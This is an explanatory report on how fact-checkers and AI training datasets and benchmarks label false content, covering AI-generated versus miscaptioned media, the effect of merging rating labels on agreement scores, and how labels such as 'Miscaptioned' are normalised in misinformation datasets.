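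Fact-checkers who followed the war as it happened had a different impression. EDMO (2025) wrote that AI was "taking over" from the out-of-context footage that had dominated earlier wars. The reasons it suggested were that realistic AI videos had become cheap and easy to make and that genuine pictures were scarce, partly because Israel had asked people not to share images of the areas hit.

The count is the better evidence for numbers because it comes from several hundred fact-checks. But it weights every fact-check equally, whether the post reached two hundred people or twenty million, so AI-made clips could have been a fifth of what fact-checkers examined and a much larger share of what people watched.

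According to EDMO's *The First AI War*, residents shared so many authentic pictures of the first strikes on Iran at the start of the war that there was little need for recycled ones. Some users wrongly claimed that a real photo of a body in the rubble of Tehran came from Syria. AI-made scenes of a destroyed Tel Aviv appeared within a day of Iran beginning to fire missiles at Israel. Old footage circulated too. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* (2025) examined a TikTok video with on-screen text announcing the largest Iranian attack in Israel's history, and filed it under the heading "Baghdad 2003".

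No comparable count exists for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, so it is unknown whether miscaptioned material was still the most common kind of false content. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* quotes Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, who said on 4 March that the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict. Such a record would not establish what share of false content was AI-generated, because the amount of old footage may have grown too. On the same day, *Narrative war* (Chopra, 2026) described recycled images, video game footage and AI-made combat scenes circulating together. AFP's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught pro-Iranian accounts using old videos to exaggerate the damage from Iranian missiles.

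### Protests, disasters and football

Miscaptioned footage is most common around protests and riots. When violence broke out in France in the summer of 2023, users posted old and unrelated videos as scenes from the riots, which EDMO (2023) called common in such situations. In June 2026, videos that supposedly showed Albanians protesting against a property development by Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law, turned out to show football supporters in Poland and Spain. That April, Euronews (2026) traced a clip of supposedly current unrest in Paris to clashes in 2022 that followed the shooting of Kurdish activists. Crowds in different European cities look much alike, and genuine footage of them is easy to find.

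Old footage is harder to find for events that never happen. The most widespread AI content in June 2026 came from a craze for generated videos of World Cup fans, many of them sexualised, which EDMO thinks probably explains that month's rise in AI content. One popular video showed a fan dressed as Adolf Hitler watching Germany play. In September, AI-made pictures of Ukrainians being dragged to the front spread in many countries, along with an image of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wearing a Palestinian flag at the United Nations.

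Natural disasters attract both miscaptioned genuine content and fabrication. In 2023, EDMO named the earthquake in Turkey and Syria as a typical occasion for reusing old footage. In September 2026, it listed false stories about the floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five most widespread in Europe and described the content only as AI-generated. The posts that Nicholas checked within a day of the flood also included real footage from Japan and India. A summary that sorts false stories by event can easily mention one kind of error and omit the other.

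Before 2023, the type of event seems to have made less difference. Dufour and colleagues compared their data with a list of major events and found little evidence that any of them changed the mix of manipulations. But their raters finished before realistic AI video was cheap, and they classified only still images in detail, although more than 60% of media-based claims involved video by then.

### Why the counts do not line up

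All these figures describe what fact-checkers chose to examine. The Google survey measured one effect of that choice, the average number of fact-checks per image. For AI-made images, the average rose sharply in early 2023, when a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, but it soon fell back to about the level of other doctored pictures. The researchers counted repeated images only once when they calculated the shares, so the attention did not inflate their figure for AI. EDMO counts articles, so ten members debunking the same picture would add ten to its count.

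The number of organisations contributing to EDMO also varies from month to month, from 32 in June 2026 to 35 in September. The organisations report their own totals in a questionnaire, as EDMO explained in an interview with the EESC, an advisory body of the European Union.

A fact-checker who finds the original of a miscaptioned photo can prove the caption false, but the Google researchers suspect that many unsuccessful searches go unpublished. Their data may therefore undercount miscaptioned pictures with no traceable original. It may also undercount AI-made pictures, because raters recorded AI only if the fact-check mentioned it, and they saw several images with signs of AI generation that the articles had not pointed out. The elephant rescue clip would count as AI-made if a rater read Facta's article, and as genuine footage in a false context if the rater read Lead Stories'.

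Sources also define the categories differently. Video game footage passed off as a missile strike is a context manipulation under the Google definitions, because the false statement is about what the images are. EDMO treats computer graphics from war games as a separate tactic from out-of-context footage. Another researcher could reasonably call the clip fabricated, because the strike never took place.

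The counts also depend on how a study treats posts with several errors, such as the old photo of a flooded room with a false caption and added rubbish. Raters for the Google survey could record both errors, so the survey's percentages can add up to more than 100%. A study that allows only one category per post has to leave out either the caption or the rubbish, and the type of error it records will look more common than the type it leaves out.

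## Why do rating scales merge different errors?

People who label thousands of posts, or run feeds that show them to millions, have good reasons to prefer a short list of labels. A short list is quick to apply and easy to read, and it allows comparisons between organisations that word their verdicts differently. Labellers also tend to agree more often when they have fewer options, which matters a great deal to researchers.

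### The practical case

Speed matters because false information gets 95% of its views within 24 hours, according to an estimate cited by Saju, Bleier and colleagues in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025). A checker may therefore reach far more of a false post's viewers by publishing "False" as soon as they disprove the caption, without first determining whether the picture is old or AI-made.

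Ratings are harder to compare without a common list of labels. During the pandemic, a Canadian research group wanted to show fact-checkers' findings about COVID-19 from around the world on one dashboard. Social Media Lab's *A Simplified Fact-checking Rating System* describes how the group collected 6,593 ratings and found 181 different wordings, even after translating them into English. With that many labels, the group could hardly have determined whether false claims were more common in one country than in another. It sorted the wordings into "True", "False", "Misleading" and "Unproven", with 99 going into "False". Some of the original labels named a technique, such as taking something out of context, while others named a degree, such as "partially false". The group put both sorts under "Misleading" because in either case the claim was not completely true. The new label no longer separated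 technique from degree, but the dashboard linked each claim to the original article, where a reader could still find the explanation.

Fixed labels also help readers. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), two Polish fact-checkers said that people instantly understand labels such as "true" and "half-true". One of them complained that such labels "make reality much simpler than it is" and preferred a verdict of about a sentence, which Full Fact and the Italian site Pagella Politica already publish. But the same person warned that a writer's choice of verbs can stir up emotion and perhaps polarise readers, a risk that fixed labels reduce.

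Platforms gain little from separating errors they treat the same way, such as those Meta labels "False" and "Altered", and a long argument over which label fits would only delay action on a post.

### Measuring agreement

If two people often disagree when labeling the same posts, the labels depend partly on who assigned them. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of posts that both raters label the same way, but this can overstate their consistency because some matches occur by chance. Two raters who each called 90 posts in 100 "false" at random would still agree on about 82.

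Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In this invented example, two raters sort 100 posts about a flood.

| | B: accurate | B: miscaptioned | B: fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: accurate** | 54 | 3 | 3 | 60 |
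| **A: miscaptioned** | 3 | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| **A: fabricated** | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 54 + 10 + 10 = 74 posts, so observed agreement is 0.74. Each rater uses "accurate" for 60% of posts and the other two labels for 20% each. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44), or 0.54.

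Merging "miscaptioned" and "fabricated" into "false" turns 14 disagreements, where one rater had chosen "miscaptioned" and the other "fabricated", into agreements, although neither rater has reviewed any post again. Observed agreement rises to 0.88, chance agreement to 0.52 and kappa to 0.75.

Merging labels can never reduce the number of posts on which raters agree. With only one label, they would agree on every post, but the label would provide no information. Kappa can still fall, because merging also raises the agreement expected by chance. Merging "accurate" with "miscaptioned" instead, so that the only choices are "fabricated" and "not fabricated", would raise the number of agreements from 74 to 80 but cut kappa to 0.38.

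A higher kappa after a merger therefore suggests that the raters often confused the original labels, but it doesn't make the merged label more useful. In the example, both raters found something wrong with the same 34 posts. They disagreed about the kind of error in 14 of them and agreed in the other 20, and the merger discards the agreements along with the disputes. Someone searching for genuine pictures of past floods could no longer pick out the ten that both raters had identified as real but miscaptioned.

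### Two hundred vaccine tweets

Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022), in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, found much the same pattern with real posts. A graduate student who knew the research on misinformation and an undergraduate who didn't labelled 200 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, using seven labels adapted mainly from Snopes. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61, and it rose to 0.77 when the researchers regrouped the seven labels into two groups.

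- One side combined "true", "mostly true" and "debunk", a label for tweets that correct a falsehood.
- The other combined "false", "mostly false", "mixture" and "unproven".

"Mixture" included claims missing significant context, so a tweet making such a claim went into the same group as the story that the vaccines contain microchips. Any claim without enough evidence to settle it also went into that group, even if it later turned out to be true.

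The researchers had started with eleven labels, including "missing context" and "potential to mislead", but struggled to distinguish them clearly. They also found that many worked examples helped the annotators, so the shorter list was probably not the only reason the final scheme was easier to use.

The study is reasonable evidence that people struggle to separate neighbouring degrees of truth. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can tell miscaptioned content from fabrication, because five of the seven labels form a scale from "true" to "false" and the researchers left out Snopes's "Miscaptioned" label. The study also used only two annotators, which is a small basis for any general rule.

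### When fact-checkers check the same claim

Professional fact-checkers also disagree about degrees of truth. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less on statements in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False". According to Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, Lim's sample of 1,503 fact-checks contained 77 that overlapped, and the verdicts matched in 49. An earlier version of Lim's study reported an agreement score (kappa) of 0.52, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). Altuncu and colleagues also describe a comparison of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 election, in which 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks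 had matching verdicts.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, repeated Lim's comparison using statements that Donald Trump made as president. The two organisations' deceptiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. They agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but the number of Pinocchios given to "Half True" statements followed no clear pattern. Merging "Pants on Fire" with "False" barely changed the correlation.

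Most of the large gaps involved exaggerations. For example, Trump claimed to have won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave this four Pinocchios, its worst ordinary rating, but PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because Trump had once received an award for donating land. The two organisations could agree on every fact about the award and still disagree about how far it supported the claim.

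Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the two organisations almost always agreed on whether a statement was true or false. This is weaker support for a two-way label than it seems, because the *Post*'s database contained only statements it had already judged false or misleading. Of the 64 statements the researchers checked that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True", only one was in the *Post*'s database. This is some evidence of agreement, although the *Post* may never have checked some of the other 63.

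The largest of these comparisons shows how a more precise label can look like a disagreement. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to find 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. The ratings matched for 521 of the claims, or 69.6%. The researchers read the other 228 pairs to find out why they differed:

| Reason for the different rating | Claims |
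|---|---|
| The organisations use different rating systems | 98 |
| They focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not identical | 57 |
| Snopes could not settle the claim, but PolitiFact did | 13 |
| They reached conflicting conclusions | 1 |

Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned", so the two can rate a photo differently without disagreeing about it. The first row includes the effect of these labels. Merging them is a sensible way to compare the two organisations, but the mismatch this removes is not evidence that Snopes applies "Miscaptioned" inconsistently.

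Lee and colleagues also compared the ratings after combining "False" with "Mostly False" and "True" with "Mostly True", which raised agreement only to 74.2%. Most of the remaining mismatches presumably had causes other than the choice between neighbouring ratings, such as the two organisations checking different claims. For example, Snopes rated the claim that five people died during the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 as "True", while PolitiFact rated the claim that only one person died that day as "False".

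A short list of labels doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 articles and labelled each one "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for only 49.3% of the articles. Their agreement was 0.38 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reporting, experts had only two choices and reached 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

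One claim in that test stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts had marked it as true, but a senior fact-checker later found a problem with it. When the only labels are "true" and "false", careful people can disagree about which one fits an overstatement like this. Adding a label for exaggeration might increase agreement in such a case, whereas adding more steps between true and false might reduce it.

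The scores from these studies are not directly comparable, because tweets, news articles and politicians' statements differ in how hard they are to judge. But the scores make it doubtful that the number of labels matters more than the property people are asked to judge.

### When a distinction is only noise

Defenders of coarse labels reasonably reply that recording a distinction doesn't teach a model anything useful if raters can't apply it consistently. In the invented example, both raters rejected 34 posts but disagreed on whether 14 of them were miscaptioned or fabricated. A model trained on rater A's labels would learn A's choice for those 14, even though the other rater was also careful.

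Sharma and colleagues met this problem in practice when they trained a program to assign their seven labels, using roughly 800 hand-labelled tweets. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a program misses posts that deserve a label or gives the label to posts that don't. The version that did best on the rarer labels scored 0.74 for "true" and 0.52 for "false", but 0.03 for "mostly true" and zero for both "mostly false" and "unproven". It was right about 55% of the time, compared with 58% for a program that gave every tweet the most common label.

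The researchers' two-way detector averaged about 0.85 across its two labels. Its task was much easier, and it learned from far more data, about 14,600 tweets labelled roughly by the reliability of the news sites they linked to. The seven-way program may therefore have failed as much because it had too few examples as because the labelling was inconsistent. Merging labels helps with both problems, so it is a sensible choice for a small dataset.

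The reply is most convincing for labels of degree, such as "half true" and "mostly false", because people can reasonably differ on how to weigh a claim's accurate parts against its inaccurate ones. The choice between "miscaptioned" and "fabricated" depends more on evidence. Once somebody has found the camera file of the 2016 flood photo, a second rater who sees it has little reason to call the photo fabricated. Where nobody has found the original, as with the clip of the elephant rescue, raters may well disagree. An "unknown" option would let them record that the origin is unsettled instead of guessing.

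A team can keep the benefits of both detailed and coarse labels by collecting detailed ones and merging them later, as Sharma and colleagues did, but it can't recover the details from a dataset where every error is labeled only "false". Even Rothermel and colleagues, who score several properties of each claim separately, group the scores into three bins when they count them. Detailed labels take longer to collect, so a team with a fixed number of hours may have to choose between a few thousand detailed labels and many more coarse ones. The better choice depends on whether anyone will need to know what kind of error each post contained.

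### What readers take from a label

Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, warns that ratings can become the only part of a fact-check that readers notice. Experiments on whether rating scales help have given mixed results. Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 results from studies of political misinformation with 20,963 participants in total. On average, fact-checks moved beliefs towards the facts by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The effect was weaker when the fact-check used a "truth scale" (a graded display such as PolitiFact's) or refuted only part of a claim.

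Amazeen and colleagues found instead that truth scales made fact-checks more effective in some conditions. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because their experiment varied the scale itself, while a meta-analysis usually has to compare experiments that also differ in other ways. The American Press Institute reports that fact-checks in the experiment corrected misinformation with or without a scale, but that readers who had a choice picked the version with one. Both studies compared having a scale with not having one, so they don't show whether a scale should use the label "miscaptioned" or "false".

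*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing the wording. Participants rated the accuracy of headlines, some of which were tagged "Disputed" or "Rated false". Both tags lowered belief in false headlines, and "Rated false" lowered it more. Neither tag affected belief in true headlines that carried no tag, but a general warning about misleading articles made people less likely to believe true headlines too.

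A wrong label can also reduce belief in true material. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), participants judged 40 political news stories, half of them true. Fact-checks written by an AI model reduced belief in the true headlines that the model had called false. By contrast, Chan, Yi and colleagues (2025) used only correct labels in *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*, so their participants never saw a true post labelled "False".

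A genuine flood photo with the wrong town in its caption is partly true and partly false, and readers may be quick to apply "False" to the photo as well as the caption. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles reporting experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, which suggests that people readily doubt genuine content.

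Participants in the headline experiments judged whether a headline was accurate, so the results can't show whether that happens with photographs. In a direct test, everyone would see the flood photo with the wrong town, labeled "False" for some people, "Miscaptioned" for others and "Real photo, different town" for a third group. They would then answer whether this town flooded and whether the photograph is real. With a good label, people would answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

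## What happens to the ratings when fact-checks become data for AI?

A reader who doubts a label can read the fact-check to see why the checker chose it, but a model trained on fact-checks often gets only what researchers copied into a dataset. That may be one sentence for the claim and a word or two for the verdict. Researchers usually also convert different organisations' ratings to one small set of labels, which is called normalisation.

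Snopes's "Miscaptioned" rating is useful to trace through AI datasets because it covers the picture as well as the claim. Some datasets keep it, while others replace it with a broader label. Several papers don't publish enough of their labeling rules to show what happened to it.

### From the web page to the dataset

Many datasets start from ClaimReview tags, which can hold both the verdict in words and a number on the publisher's scale. According to the Reporters' Lab's *What exactly is the Fact-Check Insights dataset?*, the number field stays empty for a rating that isn't on the scale. "Miscaptioned" names a kind of error, so it has no obvious place between "true" and "false". Anyone who works from the numbers has to skip such ratings or make up a number for them.

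ClaimReview allows for a five-step rating scale, from 1 for "False" to 5 for "True". But Woloszyn, Schaeffer and colleagues (2020) note that not every organisation uses it, so they had to sort the verdicts into categories themselves for *Untrue.News*, a search engine for false stories.

### Datasets that keep the rating

*MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) collected 34,918 claims from 26 English-language fact-checking sites and kept 165 of the sites' own labels. Snopes has twelve of these, including "miscaptioned", "misattributed", "legend" and "scam". The researchers merged only obvious variants within a site, such as "distorts" and "distorts the facts", and dropped labels with fewer than five claims. They decided against a common scale because the sites' guidelines often didn't make clear how their ratings corresponded to those of other sites.

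Their model had to learn which labels correspond instead. It represented each label as a list of numbers, and each claim, combined with web search results about it, as another list. To score a label for a claim, it multiplied the two lists item by item and added up the products. It then picked the highest-scoring label among those the site uses. Training adjusts the lists, so labels that different sites give to similar claims tend to end up with similar numbers. For example, "incorrect" at Africa Check and "false" at Snopes can end up with similar lists without anyone specifying that they match.

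This worked better than a separate model for each site, but the model still predicted the rarer Snopes labels poorly. Macro F1, the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, was 0.097 for Snopes. The scores for its twelve labels therefore add up to only about 1.16. If the model scored 0.7 on "false", for example, the other eleven labels would average about 0.04.

That is weak evidence that a model can't learn what "miscaptioned" means. The 2019 model used the text of the claim and snippets of search results, without the pictures. A person would also struggle to tell a miscaptioned photo from a fabricated one after reading only a sentence about it.

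*FakeCovid* (Shahi and Nandini, 2020) collected 5,182 fact-checks about the pandemic from 92 organisations. Shahi and Nandini reduced 86 ratings, some of which differed only in a capital letter, to 23. They kept separate classes for "Miscaptioned" and "Out of Context", a rating they took from Lead Stories. If two fact-checkers trace the same flood photo to an earlier flood, it can therefore end up in different classes just because their organisations use different words.

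To train a program to detect false news, Shahi and Nandini then reduced the 23 classes to two. "False" had 4,132 articles, about 80% of the total, and "Others" had the 1,050 from the remaining 22 classes. "Others" included "Miscaptioned", "True", and even "Four Pinocchios or Pants on Fire", the class for ridiculous falsehoods. The split was convenient because the researchers wanted a tool for a first rough screening and most of their articles were rated "False". But a program that learned this split perfectly would not flag miscaptioned photos.

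### Datasets that replace it

In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) sorted about 60,000 fact-checks into "True" and "False". Ratings such as "mostly true" and "correct attribution" became "True". "Mostly false", "unproven" and "legend" became "False", as did fake quotations, misleadingly edited media and anything that mixed true and false. This made 90% of the claims "False". The paper doesn't mention "Miscaptioned", but that rating almost certainly became "False" too, since a real photo with a false caption is at best a mix of true and false.

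Some of these choices change the question as well as the label. "Unproven" means the checker could not settle the claim, so it would be reasonable for a model to give it a 50% probability of being true, but the reference answer is "False". "Correct attribution" means a quotation comes from the person credited with it. Translating this as "True" is right if the dataset records the claim as "the mayor said the dam had burst", but wrong if it records only "the dam had burst" and the mayor was mistaken.

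*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues at Google, 2023) introduced FactCheckQA, a dataset for measuring how often models agree with fact-checkers. The researchers sorted its 20,871 claims by searching the verdicts for particular words. A verdict containing "false" or "scam" counted as false, and one containing "correct" counted as true unless the phrase was "not correct". This produced 12,515 false claims and 1,710 true ones. The other 6,646 had verdicts that fit neither label, including mixtures, satire, outdated truths and claims that mislead without stating anything false, and the researchers set them aside as "nuanced".

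The paper gives only some examples of the rules. "Miscaptioned" contains none of the words in those examples, so it would probably count as nuanced. "Real photo, false caption" describes the same error but would count as false, so the label would depend on how the checker phrased the verdict.

Setting difficult verdicts aside seems better than forcing them into "true" or "false", but it limits what the main score covers. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model had a balanced accuracy of 0.80, the average of its accuracy on true claims and on false ones. That figure excludes the nuanced claims, which make up almost a third of the dataset. A separate test of those claims used open-ended questions and another model as judge, and the best result was 0.58. Bashlovkina and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable.

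FACTors, the collection of 118,112 fact-checks by Altuncu and colleagues, has six labels: true, partially true, false, misleading, unverifiable and other. The researchers read the verdicts shorter than five words and assigned labels to 68 of them by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on those examples to label the remaining 45,803. The model labelled 84.9% of unseen test examples correctly. At that rate, it would have mislabelled about 6,900 of the remaining fact-checks. The researchers reviewed the 1,564 labels about which the model was least confident, so they probably caught some of these errors. But the test used fact-checks with short verdicts, and the model may have done worse on the rest.

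A one-word verdict like "Miscaptioned" would have come up in the manual review, but the paper does not print the 68 translations. One example in the Hugging Face copy of the data hints at how miscaptioning was labelled. Its verdict explains that the man in a video is a different person, and its normalised label is "false" rather than "misleading".

ClaimsKG, a database of 74,066 claims from 13 fact-checking sites, translates the sites' ratings into "true", "false", "mixture" and "other". It does this because, according to the notes for its collection software, individual ratings are often hard to apply or interpret objectively, but everyone can agree on how to translate them into these four categories. Augenstein and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same variety of ratings.

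Even with four categories, people may not agree on where "Miscaptioned" belongs. Woloszyn and colleagues, who adopted these categories, define "false" as completely false, "mixed" as partly accurate, and "other" as anything that has no clear verdict or doesn't fit elsewhere. The old flood photo could go under "false" because its caption is wrong, under "mixed" because the photo is real, or under "other" because the rating describes a kind of error. GESIS, the German research institute that hosts the database, counts 9,342 false, 3,071 mixture and 2,526 other claims from Snopes, but these totals don't show which group contains the miscaptioned ones.

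The table compares the datasets, including FactSpan, which contains 61,514 claims in 30 languages. To build FactSpan, Saju and colleagues converted ratings into five labels and then merged those into two.

| Team | Dataset or task | Labels | What "Miscaptioned" becomes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augenstein and colleagues | MultiFC | 165, of which Snopes has 12 | Miscaptioned | Published list of labels |
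| Shahi and Nandini | FakeCovid dataset | 23 | Miscaptioned | Published definition |
| Shahi and Nandini | FakeCovid detector | 2 | Others | Published rule |
| Fontana and colleagues | Test of open models | 2 | Almost certainly "False" | Inferred from the rules; no full mapping in the paper |
| Bashlovkina and colleagues | FactCheckQA | 3 | Probably "other" | Inferred from sample rules; no full list in the paper |
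| Altuncu and colleagues | FACTors | 6 | Unclear | No mapping in the paper |
| Saju and colleagues | FactSpan | 5, then 2 | Unclear among the five; probably "False" among the two | Only sample translations in the paper |
| GESIS | ClaimsKG | 4 | Unclear | Mapping in a separate file, not in the dataset description |

ClaimsKG, FACTors and FactCheckQA keep the fact-checker's original verdict beside the normalised label, so other researchers can start again from the original wording. This does not help a model trained or scored only on the normalised label.

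### One fact-check, opposite labels

Two studies put PolitiFact's "Half True" rating on opposite sides of a true/false split. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims, using five, three and then two labels. With two labels, "Half True" counted as mostly true. Saju and colleagues translated the same rating as "Partly False/Misleading", which became "False" when they reduced their labels to two.

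Both choices are defensible, since one team gave more weight to the accurate part of a "Half True" statement and the other to what it omits or takes out of context. ClaimsKG appears to use a third option, a "mixture" category that combines "Half True" with "Mostly True" and "Mostly False". It puts 10,502 of PolitiFact's 22,373 fact-checks in that category, which is far too many for "Half True" alone.

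About 20% of the PolitiFact claims that Sahitaj and colleagues used are rated "Half True". Suppose two models each judge 100 PolitiFact claims, 20 of them rated "Half True", and both get 60 of the other 80 right. Model A calls all the "Half True" claims true, and model B calls them all false.

| | "Half True" counts as true | "Half True" counts as false |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 80% |

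Each model beats the other by 20 points under one of the rules, though neither model's answers change. A program that always answered "false" would score 47% on the claims that Sahitaj and colleagues used under their rule, and 67% under the second rule. Scores from different studies therefore can't show that one model is better than another unless the studies translated the ratings in the same way.

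The number of labels also affects the score. The best model in the study by Sahitaj and colleagues, Llama 3.3 with web search results, was right 40.5% of the time with five labels, 58.9% with three and 73.4% with two. The score from guessing also rose, from 21.3% to 37.1% and then 50.1%, so the model's lead over guessing grew by only about four points.

Some mergers are less contentious. Sahitaj and colleagues counted "Pants on Fire" as "False" because they wanted to measure truthfulness, not ridiculousness. Saju and colleagues did the same. A model trained on the merged labels can't learn which claims PolitiFact found ridiculous, but the labels still correctly mark those claims as false.

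Two schemes can also put "Miscaptioned" in opposite classes. The FakeCovid detector groups it with everything that isn't "False", while the rules of Fontana and colleagues almost certainly count it as "False". If the detector leaves a miscaptioned photo unflagged, it is right under the first scheme and wrong under the second.

### What one hundred "false" posts leave out

Suppose a dataset contains 100 posts labelled "false". Sixty have genuine media with a false caption, 15 have fabricated media, and 25 have no media. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the finding that people misdescribe existing pictures more often than they fabricate new ones.

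Information theory offers a way to measure what the single label omits. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For each kind of post, multiply its share by the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share, then add up the results:

0.60 × log₂(1/0.60) + 0.15 × log₂(1/0.15) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) ≈ 0.44 + 0.41 + 0.50 = 1.35 bits per post

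Replacing the three kinds with "false" therefore discards about 1.35 bits per post. The loss would be 1.58 bits if the three kinds were equally common, and zero if all 100 posts were miscaptioned.

Some of this information can be recovered if the dataset includes the posts, because anyone can see whether a post has a picture. That accounts for about 0.81 of the 1.35 bits. The remaining 0.54 bits concern whether the media item is genuine, which is harder to recover. Scoring the picture and the claim separately, as VeriTaS does, would preserve that information.

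The label "false" doesn't show whether a particular post's media is fabricated or genuine. A person or model that took it to mean "fabricated picture" would be right about 15 of the 75 posts with media (20%) and would wrongly dismiss the 60 genuine items. One that assumed every item was genuine would be right 80% of the time but would accept all 15 fabrications as real.

### Claims that never reach the dataset

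Researchers who test models on text often try to remove claims about pictures before translating the ratings. Bashlovkina and colleagues cite a MultiFC claim about a video of a water jet flipping a child in a park. The dataset doesn't include the video, so asking a model whether it agrees with the claim makes little sense. Sahitaj and colleagues left out social media posts for a different reason, that PolitiFact had rated most of them as fake. This removed 5,639 of their 23,495 claims, probably including many of the miscaptioned photos.

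A filter that removed every post with media would leave only 25 of the 100 hypothetical posts. Nobody could then mistake "false" for a verdict on a picture, but the dataset would contain no examples of the most common kind of error in the original 100.

Filters used in practice probably miss many claims that depend on media. Saju and colleagues started with about 87,400 claims and used GPT models to remove 19,926 that lacked enough text to check. They then removed another 5,204 that depended strongly on media. Even if all 25,130 removed claims had depended on a picture or video, they would make up only 29% of the total. In Google's survey of English-language fact-checks, about 80% of recent claims depended on media. The two collections differ in language, period and definition, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many verdicts about pictures remain in the dataset as verdicts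 on text alone.

A model trained on fact-check ratings could learn something untrue. For example, a post might illustrate a real flood with a photo of the wrong town. A checker rates the post "False" because of the photo, but the claim field may say only that the river burst its banks this week, which is true. If the dataset omits the photo, it contains a true sentence labeled "false".

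## Which errors do truthfulness benchmarks for language models count as one?

Truthfulness labels for AI come from benchmarks as well as fact-checks. Most benchmarks use only text, so the errors they catch are wrong dates for real events, real studies credited with the wrong findings, exaggerated figures and invented organisations. Researchers often call all of these hallucinations, a loose term for a model's false or unsupported statements.

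### True or false

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, including one about what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false statement, so "I have no comment" passes. The benchmark scores informativeness separately, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by giving that answer to every question.

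Under that rule, a wrong date, a misreported study and an invented expert each make an answer untruthful. So does an exaggeration, unless the rater thinks it is close enough to the truth. The label applies to the whole answer, so one false sentence has the same effect as five. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, make the same criticism of two-way labels for summaries, which also don't show which part is wrong.

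### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, consists of short factual questions that each have a single right answer. The grader marks each reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so admitting to not knowing does not count as a wrong answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a similar but harder test, for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. They added a label for partly correct answers and published their full instructions to the grader, which is also a language model. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and marks the reply "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference or differs from it in meaning.

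One of their examples asks which county contained the farm in an Arkansas court case. The reference answer is Faulkner County, so a model that replies "Polk County" is marked wrong. Polk County exists, but a county the model had made up would get the same label. The grader couldn't tell the two apart from the reference answer and would have to look up whether the county exists. Likewise, if a question asks which study reported a finding, naming the wrong study gets the same grade as naming an imaginary one. A wrong date for a real event is also labeled "incorrect".

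Labels for exaggerated figures are less predictable. For a type of coke with a heating value of 24.8 million Btu per ton, the researchers count "28.0" as incorrect but "25" as partly correct. Under the grader's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", yet "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28. A height of 1.75 metres is accepted as correct for someone 1.73 metres tall, despite a rule that numbers must match to the last significant figure. A slight overstatement can therefore get different labels depending on which example the grader follows. A clearly wrong figure gets the same label whether it is a tenth too high or ten times too high.

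The main score is:

net score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions

Partly correct answers and unanswered questions add nothing. The researchers also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

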